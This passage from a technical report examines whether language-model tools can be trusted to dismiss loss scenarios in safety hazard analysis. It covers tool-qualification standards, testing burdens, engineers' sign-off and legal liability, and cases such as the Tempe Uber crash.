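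Researchers could partly test a tool's feasibility judgements using scenarios whose answers are known. Accident records supply scenarios that are certainly feasible, since they happened. The test also needs scenarios that are certainly infeasible, because otherwise a tool that labelled everything feasible would get a perfect score. These are mainly scenarios ruled out by physics or by the design, such as those that exceed a limit set by a gearbox. No one can compile a list of things that workers will certainly never do. A high score would therefore justify relying on the tool for physical questions, but it would be little evidence that the tool's other judgements are reliable.

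### How standards already let tools replace human checks

Safety standards have long covered this kind of reliance on tools, which they call tool qualification. Under these standards, the less anyone checks a tool's output, the more evidence the team needs that the tool works.

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the team rates tool impact and tool error detection, which together give a tool confidence level (TCL). Tool impact is TI1 if a tool malfunction could neither put an error into the product nor let one through, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that its process would prevent or catch the malfunction, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases.

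| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A program that dismisses loss scenarios could let an error through, so its impact is TI2. If engineers examine every dismissal and would almost certainly notice a bad one, the tool is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. If nobody examines the dismissals, it is at TCL3 and needs the most rigorous qualification.

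The detection rating is the weak point. A team may claim TD1 because an engineer reviews every verdict, but in the mammogram experiment even the most experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly only 45.5 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Tests with planted scenarios would show whether the team's confidence is justified.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classifies tools by how they can affect the final software. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the code that runs. T2 tools test or verify the design, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that becomes part of the running system. For T2 and T3, the team must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For T3, it also needs evidence that the tool meets its specification.

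These classes fit hazard analysis badly. The standard's examples of T1 include requirements tools that generate no code, and a team could put a scenario-screening tool there too. The tool would then be subject to the lightest demands, although wrongly dismissing one scenario could remove a safety requirement before any code exists. T2 describes the danger better, because such a tool typically fails by missing a problem.

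Aviation has the clearest rule. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The companion document DO-330 sets out five levels of rigour for qualifying it. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them normally falls under the lightest level. If the team also uses its result to justify skipping some other check, the tool must meet the next level up for the most critical software. Dismissing a loss scenario as infeasible has this effect, because it cancels the design work and tests that would have followed. Both documents concern software, and other guidance covers the safety assessment of an aircraft, so for loss scenarios the rule is only an analogy.

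### Whether a language model could qualify

A compiler can qualify because a specification determines what counts as correct output. Feasibility has no such specification. Siddique explains that the right rating of a failure depends on where people will use the system, that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis is complete, and that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for one machine. (Siddique's further objection, that qualifying a tool does nothing about its effect on the engineer's thinking, applies even to a tool that passes.)

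ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its maker developed it, validation by testing, and development to a safety standard. For a tool built on a language model, only testing is practical. A record of use applies only to the version that was used, and suppliers often replace their models. Customers rarely see enough of the training process to assess it, and no supplier trains a general model to a functional safety standard.

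The rarer wrong dismissals have to be, the more testing a tool needs. In the earlier example, dismissing a scenario was worthwhile only if the chance that it was feasible was below one in 5,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a tool's dismissals meet that limit, a team would have to check about 15,000 of them (3 ÷ 0.0002), in a sample that resembles the tool's real work, and find no mistakes. For stopping distances, a computer can generate that many cases and compare the tool's answers with a trusted calculation, but nobody has 15,000 verified answers about whether workers will take a short cut.

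International guidance on AI in safety systems supports the same conclusion. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI by how people use it and by how far existing methods can show it to be safe. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that a team uses only during development, for example as an offline support tool. Technology in Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III, and some standards forbid AI altogether.

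A language model that gives free-form verdicts on feasibility looks most like Class III, because nobody can yet list the properties that would make its verdicts reliable. A model restricted to matching identical scenarios might reach Class II. But the report's classification was written for safety functions, which reduce a risk that the team has already found, while a team that judges loss scenarios is still finding the risks. At levels B1 and B2, the report also allows only models that have stopped learning, which would exclude a tool that keeps adjusting to its users' corrections.

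A successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that work on Part 1, which will contain the requirements, became an official project in May 2024. The latest recorded step is the close of the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, a set of examples, on 11 April 2026.

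According to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of Part 1 includes AI used "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". Siddique adds that an annex covers the qualification of AI tools. It is open to interpretation whether "design" includes the hazard analysis that determines which functions a system needs, so a team that wants to rely on the specification should settle this with its assessor. Companies already apply the existing rules to AI in a narrower sense. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications*, for example, describes how to classify and qualify the toolchains used to build AI systems. A sound toolchain makes it more likely that a model is what its developers intended, but it does not establish that the model's output about a hazard is correct.

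A team can use a language model without qualifying it as a judge if the model only extracts the speed, slope, friction and detection distance from the scenario, and a short conventional program does the calculation. The team can then qualify the program by ordinary means. The extraction remains a risk, because if the model records a sloping road as level, the program will use the wrong slope. To reduce this risk, the tool should print the extracted values beside the original text and use the worst plausible value for anything the text does not state.

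### Sorting the judgements

What would justify delegation differs from one kind of judgement to another.

| Judgement | What would justify leaving a dismissal to a tool | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a duplicate? | The same unsafe control action and the same chain of causes, in a fixed format | Scenarios that are merely similar |
| Does it contradict the model? | The contradicted statement is a fact about the design that someone has verified | Contradictions with assumptions about the world |
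| Do physical limits rule it out? | A checked formula excludes it even with the worst value of every input | Anything that some value in the range would allow |
| Is it outside the operational design domain? | A tested barrier enforces the limit, and the list includes the barrier's failure as a scenario | Limits that exist only in a manual |
| Would people behave like this? | Nothing available today | All of it, with evidence from the site |
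| Is the risk acceptable? | Nothing, because this is a decision and has no correct answer to compute | All of it |

Identifying duplicates is the safest judgement to leave to a tool, because a copy of the scenario stays on the list. Near-duplicates are riskier. In one of the two runway scenarios, for example, water keeps the wheels from spinning up, and in the other it makes braked wheels slide. A tool that merges similar entries could lose one of these scenarios, but it can safely group them for an engineer to read together.

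Letting a tool dismiss every scenario that contradicts the model is risky, even though finding contradictions seems well suited to a computer. Such a tool, working from the original model of the car door lock, would have dismissed the skid, which is the scenario Innes and colleagues set out to find. It would be safer to decide in advance which of the model's statements are confirmed facts about the system and which are beliefs about roads, weather or people. If a scenario has the parking sensor sending a command directly to the door locks, and an inspection has confirmed that no such connection exists, the tool can dismiss it. If a scenario contradicts one of the beliefs, the tool should flag it as a test of that belief.

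For physical limits, the inputs matter more than the formula. Take the 30-tonne machine whose gearing holds it to 10 kilometres an hour and whose sensors detect people at 20 metres. On a route that slopes downhill with gradient *s*, the formula for its stopping distance becomes

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*g*(μ − *s*))

With a one-second delay, the machine stops in about 7 metres on level ice with μ = 0.1. If wet ice lowers μ to 0.05, it needs about 11 metres, which is still short enough to avoid the worker. But on wet ice with a downhill gradient of 3 per cent, it needs about 22 metres and hits the worker. A tool or an engineer testing one bad condition at a time would miss this. A tool can try every combination within the stated ranges in a moment, so it is better than an engineer at this sort of question. People still have to supply the ranges. If the survey of the route missed a ramp, the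 tool will wrongly dismiss the scenario even though its calculation is exact.

A tool can compare a scenario with the written operational design domain just as easily, but the comparison is little help in deciding whether the scenario is feasible. The crew at Warsaw landed with a tailwind above the limit in force, and a tool that assumed crews always stay within the limit would have ruled out their landing in advance.

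Tools should not dismiss scenarios that depend on human behaviour, because neither a tool nor an engineer can establish by reasoning alone that people won't do something. Engineers have no great advantage in judging behaviour, as Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions showed. A language model may be useful for suggesting what people might do, but one report from someone who works on the site outweighs the model's prediction that they wouldn't.

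The table includes accepting a risk only because it is easily mistaken for one of the other judgements. A tool can calculate how likely a scenario is, but whether that likelihood is low enough depends on the organisation's legal duties and on what it is prepared to take responsibility for.

### Letting tools add scenarios but not remove them

A simpler rule, which would avoid this sorting, is that a tool may add scenarios to the list but only a person may remove one. This rule makes sense because wrongly dismissing a scenario is worse than raising a false alarm. It also fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found, that people and AI do better together at creating content than at choosing between options.

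The strict rule increases engineers' workload. Suppose a tool proposes 2,000 scenarios, of which 800 are exact duplicates, 200 contradict verified facts about the design, and another 300 can be ruled out by calculation. An engineer must read all 2,000, which takes 167 hours at five minutes each. If the tool may remove these three groups, the remaining 700 take 58 hours.

Whether the 108 hours are worth saving depends on how the engineers would use them instead. If the company can pay for the extra hours, it should. Removing duplicates is harmless, but each of the other 500 removals saves only five minutes, or about a hundredth of an engineer-day. The expected loss from a missed scenario, using the earlier figure, is 10,000 engineer-days, so a five-minute look is worthwhile even if it would rescue a real scenario only once in a million times. No realistic amount of testing could show that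 a tool's dismissals are that reliable, and only a calculation simple enough for people to verify in full comes close.

The answer changes if the hours are fixed. An engineer with 80 hours has 2.4 minutes for each of the 2,000 scenarios, or almost seven for each of the 700. Suppose that 30 per cent of the remaining scenarios are feasible, and that spending five more minutes on a feasible one lowers the chance of wrongly dismissing it by one percentage point. Each extra five minutes then prevents 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 wrongful dismissals on average. If the losses are similar, letting the tool remove entries does more good than harm as long as fewer than three in 1,000 of its removals are wrong. Under these conditions, the strict rule uses time on easy cases that would prevent more mistakes on hard ones.

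A manager can often choose whether the team's hours are fixed. With 2,000 scenarios, there is little excuse for treating them as fixed, since the saving is less than three weeks of one person's work. With 100,000, reading every scenario would take about five years, and if a company insisted on it, engineers would probably sign off on scenarios without judging them.

The strict rule is also harder to follow than it sounds, because ranking and sampling remove scenarios too. A rule about deleting entries would not have applied when Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cut 125 combinations to 25. To be meaningful, the rule has to cover ranking and sampling, and the team has to record what the generator never tried.

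A workable rule lets the tool set scenarios aside on a few approved grounds: exact duplication, contradiction of a verified design fact, or a physical calculation with worst-case inputs. Each rejected scenario stays in the file with the reason and the values behind it. Any engineer can restore one without filling in a form, but nobody can use the tool's verdict to overrule a colleague who wants to keep a scenario. Compared with letting the tool decide alone, the only errors these interventions can add are false alarms. They cannot cause a feasible scenario to be missed, which is the more dangerous half of the problem that Vaccaro and colleagues found when people overrule a better judge.

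Engineers should also read a random sample of the entries the tool sets aside. If they find no mistakes in 300, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the entries set aside are wrong. That is enough to catch a faulty formula or a misread unit, but it cannot show that the error rate is as low as one in 5,000. Sampling should therefore be used in addition to the restriction to approved grounds, not in place of it.

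Letting a tool add scenarios is most valuable after the analysis is over. Engineers rarely return to scenarios they have dismissed, but a tool that stores the values behind each dismissal can recheck every one when the design changes and restore any scenario whose dismissal no longer holds. At Shell's plant in Moerdijk, such a tool could have restored the runaway reaction scenario on the day the catalyst's composition changed, if someone had listed the composition as a condition and entered the new one.

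## Assigning responsibility inside the company and in law

When a catalyst changes, a tool can restore a dismissed scenario only if somebody has the job of entering the new composition. Somebody also has to check the tool's work, answer for the mistakes and approve the grounds on which it may dismiss scenarios. In a company that develops autonomous vehicles, different people usually have these jobs, and the law may not hold any of them personally responsible.

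### Who does what

Job titles vary between companies, but the work on loss scenarios involves seven roles.

| Role | Work on loss scenarios |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Runs the tool, completes each chain of causes and gathers evidence |
| STPA facilitator | Keeps the team to the method and controls scope, pace and quality |
| Lead safety engineer | Decides whether scenarios are feasible and approves the grounds on which a tool may set them aside |
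| Project manager | Provides time and staff, and gets the fixes done |
| Independent assessor | Checks the decisions, and how the team reached them, from outside the project |
| Executive | Accepts the remaining risk or stops the release |
| Regulator | Reviews the company's evidence and can refuse or withdraw approval |

In the example of the 30-tonne machine whose gearing limits it to 10 kilometres an hour, a language model proposes that the machine slides on ice and hits a worker, and the analyst completes the causal chain. A brake specialist supplies the stopping distance, and a survey shows that the routes are level. The lead safety engineer decides that the scenario is infeasible and signs the dismissal. The independent assessor repeats the calculation and asks when the survey took place.

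The executive accepts the risk that remains, including the risk from dismissed scenarios. A dismissal could be wrong, and it holds only while the tyres, gearing and routes stay the same. A fleet manager might order different tyres, or a site manager might open a route with a ramp, without ever having read the hazard analysis. The record should therefore name someone to watch each condition, and the site's procedures should require a slope survey before a new route opens.

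The project manager has no say in dismissing a scenario as infeasible, because every feasible scenario adds work and expense to the project. A manager who thinks a fix isn't worth the cost can ask the executive to accept the risk instead. In a small company one person may hold several roles, but nobody should check their own decisions.

### What the standards require

SAE J3307, the cross-industry standard for STPA, addresses some of these roles. The chair of the task force that wrote it told the MIT STAMP Workshop that it covers management support, participants, facilitators and an implementation plan, with an example plan in an appendix. A companion document, SAE J3187, explains how to do the analysis.

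J3307 binds a company mainly through contracts. Thomas and Young report that government bodies, large organisations and supply chains now require STPA, and a contract can cite the standard to define compliance. J3307 requires documents for each sub-step, so an assessor can see which scenarios a team wrote. But feasibility is judged after STPA's last step, so the required documents can be complete without showing who dismissed a scenario or why.

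Thomas and Young recommend requiring certified practitioners, an implementation plan and formal sign-off from a lead STPA engineer on high-visibility or high-consequence projects. In the government project they audited, a required signature would at least have made one person state that the team had followed the method.

An engineer's signature on a loss scenario analysis could mean several things, and the choice matters. An engineer can honestly confirm that a team followed the method, but cannot know that the list of scenarios is complete. A signature could also mean that every dismissal is correct, which is a dangerous promise when there are many of them. If a tool dismisses 5,000 scenarios and each dismissal has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so the engineer would almost certainly be signing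 a false statement.

ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment to be reviewed by someone outside the department that produced it. The reviewer must be independent of that department in management, resources and authority to release the product. This strictest degree of independence applies whatever safety level the analysis assigns, which is sensible because a team that wrongly rated a hazard as minor could otherwise escape the review that might catch the error. The standard also requires the name and signature of the person responsible for releasing the product for production. It does not require a signature on each dismissed scenario, or require the reviewer to reassess them all.

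UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It gives developers long lists of topics to consider, and for many of these, developers must explain any omission. An independent assessor then examines the case. This is a useful model for dismissing loss scenarios, because the person who wants to leave something out has to justify it.

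None of these standards specifies whether a person must judge feasibility. A company could use a tool for much of that work and still comply, as long as it could justify the tool to an assessor.

### Signing work that a machine produced

Professional bodies have stricter rules about signatures. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids engineers from signing documents on subjects in which they lack competence or documents "not prepared under their direction and control".

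NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the principle of "responsible charge", meaning direct control and personal supervision of engineering work, to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer had used AI to draft a technical report and a set of design documents. The engineer reviewed the report thoroughly but only skimmed the design documents, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The Board concluded that the engineer had not kept responsible charge because the review was cursory. It did not consider the use of an AI drafting tool unethical in itself.

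By this test, an engineer could sign for a stopping-distance program after checking its formula, setting its input ranges and reading a sample of its results. Signing a language model's free-form verdicts without examining them would be much harder to justify, because the engineer has directed little more than the prompt.

The UK Engineering Council's *Guidance on Risk* asks engineers to apply professional and responsible judgement and to ensure that lasting systems for oversight and scrutiny are in place. The Statement of Ethical Principles, which the Council publishes with the Royal Academy of Engineering, limits engineers to work in which they are competent or competently supervised. These general principles also apply to work done with AI, but they do not specify how much of a machine's output an engineer must read before signing.

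Professional engineering codes have limited force in the car industry. Many US states exempt a manufacturer's employees from the licensing rules for engineers, and registration with the UK Engineering Council is voluntary in most fields. A car company's lead safety engineer may therefore have no professional licence to lose, and the duty to review loss scenarios properly then comes from the employer or the law.

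### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* places the main duty on an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be a company. Each authorised vehicle must have one. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test, which means travelling safely and legally without anyone controlling or monitoring it.

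Individual responsibility arises from the information that the company gives the government. Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it supplies information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety, or fails to supply required safety information. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel.

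Wrongly dismissing a scenario could lead to this offence. Suppose a company relies on a tool's verdict to report that pedestrians cannot cross a certain road, when in fact they can. Section 24 does not require anyone to have known that the report was false. The company's defence is to prove that it took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence". Tests of the tool with planted scenarios, samples of its dismissals and a record of who approved its rules would be good evidence of diligence. A log in which one engineer accepted 5,000 verdicts in an afternoon would be evidence that diligence was lacking.

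The Act also allows the government to make a company nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for this information. If the company commits the section 24 offence, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they can prove their own diligence in trying to prevent it. The company's diligence does not protect them, so they could be guilty even when the company has a complete defence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing or false information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The Act's wording appears to allow the longer sentence for a nominated individual as well.

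Senior managers are liable if they consent to the company's offence or connive in it. An engineer who is neither a nominated individual nor a senior manager may still have to explain why a loss scenario was dismissed, because the government can require a company to send a particular current or former worker to answer its questions. A worker who knowingly gives a misleading answer commits an offence.

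Most of this has yet to take effect. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, proposes that vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the details of authorisation for a later consultation. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the transport minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament he would present the principles for approval in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of that year. A copy of the Act from UK Parliament labels section 24 "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

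A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services is further ahead. Lightwood (2026) announced the scheme's regulations on 23 April in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*. More of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State issued Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations* (2026). But in September, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that nobody had used the permit route. London's first robotaxis, which run on software from the British company Wayve, operate under ordinary private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver.

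### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance after release.

The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements with different legal effects. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary from the month before the vote, explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for others, including the United States, China and Canada, which can decide whether and how to put it into national law. In *United Nations Global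 Technical Regulation automated driving systems*, for example, Transport Canada asks the public for comments and leaves open the possibility of changing the rules to fit Canadian law.

The binding version is Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the UN working group that drafted it expects it to enter into force in January 2027. (UN News gave the date as about a month after adoption, but the British government also expected early 2027.)

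The manufacturer has to submit a safety case. An approval authority reviews it and, as Inside Global Tech describes, audits the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The audit should catch wrongly dismissed scenarios, but these are hard to spot if the authority receives only the final list. The manufacturer should therefore keep the scenarios it dismissed in the file and let the auditors choose some to examine.

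Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes the company's organisation part of what an authority assesses. Under draft guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should verify that the company's safety policy covers organisational structure and governance. Under the draft's interpretation, one requirement also means managing the qualifications and experience of people who make decisions affecting safety.

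These rules don't directly address who should judge a scenario, but if an engineer decides, the company has to show that the engineer is competent. If a tool decides, the sensible reading is that the same requirement applies to whoever approved the tool's rules, because that person made the decision that affects safety.

The EU already had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and these also place duties on the manufacturer. The text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and sets criteria for assessing whether their safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks.

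### Two European laws on AI and products

The EU's AI Act looks like a more promising source for a rule that people must decide. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to disregard or override the output, and the article mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

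However, these rules barely apply to the hazard analysis of a car. Article 14 does not apply directly to a self-driving car, because the Act leaves vehicle type approval to the EU's separate vehicle laws. Those laws must take the Act's requirements into account when they are amended. A tool that screens loss scenarios in an engineering office is not normally a high-risk system either, because it is not a safety component of the vehicle and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include engineering analysis.

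The dates therefore matter less here than in other industries. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied its high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will probably affect decisions to dismiss loss scenarios more. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and certain other damage caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

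Careful reasoning for dismissing a loss scenario does not protect the manufacturer if the vehicle turns out to be defective. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but its own engineers' ignorance is not enough, and countries can exclude this defence in some cases. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the vehicle was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A company that deletes its rejected scenarios could find it hard to defend itself.

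| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Who bears the duty | Must a person judge each scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation expected in the second half of 2027 | The company, and possibly a nominated individual | No |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, expected in force in January 2027 | The manufacturer | No |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Does not apply directly to type-approved cars | Providers and users of high-risk systems | No |
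| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain | No |

The law lets a company choose between an engineer and a tool, but the company remains responsible for the result. Of the four, only the British Act can make a named person share criminal liability for safety information, and only if the government uses its power to require a nomination.

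### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that the law can blame someone who had little control over a hazard. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

The NTSB published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour (20 metres per second). With a one-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 49 metres.

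Uber's software classified the woman crossing the road in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in.

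In STPA terms, the software withheld a braking command because its process model was wrong, and no part had to break. The human part of the scenario was plainly feasible, since people cross city streets between junctions. The NTSB's report does not show that an engineer considered this scenario and formally dismissed it. The company may have built the system without anyone asking whether the scenario could happen.

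Nobody in Uber's self-driving unit had the specific job of asking whether a loss scenario was feasible. According to the NTSB, the unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager to assess and reduce risk. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn. Its managers could review recordings of how operators behaved but rarely did so. The company had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

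Vasquez had been watching a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. The Board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and weak supervision by the state.

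In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability against Uber as a company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody who designed the software, set the one-second delay or removed the second operator faced criminal charges.

The safety drivers in London's robotaxis are in a similar position. Under the British Act, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously while a person is monitoring it so that they can step in immediately. The new scheme of company responsibility therefore does not cover journeys supervised in this way.

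### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish calls such an operator a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

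An engineer who signs a tool's dismissals could end up in the same position. Suppose a company gives one engineer two weeks, or 80 hours, to approve 5,000 of them. That leaves about 58 seconds for each, which is too short to find evidence on a single assumption. The engineer didn't choose the tool, set the deadline or write the vehicle description that the tool used. If a dismissal leads to a death, the file will show the engineer's name beside that dismissal, and it may also contain a company rule that engineers must check every entry.

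The engineer is in one way worse placed than Vasquez, who could have prevented the crash by watching the road. No engineer could properly judge 5,000 scenarios in the time available, however hard they concentrated. Giving an engineer the last word can therefore make a company look careful while the tool still makes the decisions in practice.

Defenders of personal sign-off make the good point that the power to sign is also the power to refuse. If a release needs a named engineer's approval, that engineer can demand more time, a better tool or a test on a wet track, and the company must respond before it can proceed. Personal liability strengthens such demands. A nominated individual under the British Act must prove their own diligence to avoid prison, so they have good reason to ask for enough staff to check a tool's work, and they can decline the nomination. NSPE's code similarly tells engineers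 to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if their judgement is overruled where life is in danger.

In January 1986 Allan McDonald, the booster rocket manufacturer's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch the space shuttle Challenger because he was worried about the cold. A vice-president signed instead. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. McDonald's refusal was useful because it put his objection on record, but it could not stop the launch because the company could have someone else sign.

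An engineer's refusal to sign needs to block the release until an executive overrules it in writing and accepts the risk under their own name. The engineer also needs to control how long the review takes and be able to refuse without risking their job. If a company grants none of this, its engineers would be safer not signing, and the public would lose little protection.

The wording of the signed statement can also help. In the earlier example, a tool set aside 1,300 of 2,000 scenarios on three approved grounds and left 700 for engineers. The lead engineer could sign a statement that they approved those grounds, that a random sample of 300 entries contained no mistakes, and that competent people judged the other 700 with the evidence in the file. The engineer can know all of this. The executive would sign separately for the risk that some of the 1,300 were wrongly set aside, because the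 executive decided how much checking to pay for.

### How developers of frontier AI compare

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have less formal arrangements than carmakers. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reviewed their published safety frameworks and found that none described in detail a systematic method for identifying hazards. The frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting. He argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk.

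Mylius proposes using STPA to fill the gap or to check what existing methods have missed. To answer the objection that STPA takes too much work, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Discovering those defects in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of online services, so it is encouraging about the amount of work required but weaker evidence of how well STPA would find the hazards of advanced AI.

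He also expects that breaking the analysis into small, traceable steps would let language models take over more of the work from human experts. Unlike a carmaker, an AI company might use its own model to judge scenarios in which that same model causes harm. The model would be far less independent than ISO 26262 requires a person reviewing a hazard analysis to be, so a different company's model or a human assessor would be a better choice.

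The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Under these voluntary commitments, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to assess the severe risks of their models and to assign internal roles, responsibilities and resources for doing so. The commitments apply to the companies and do not require a named person to judge whether a loss scenario is feasible or to sign its dismissal.
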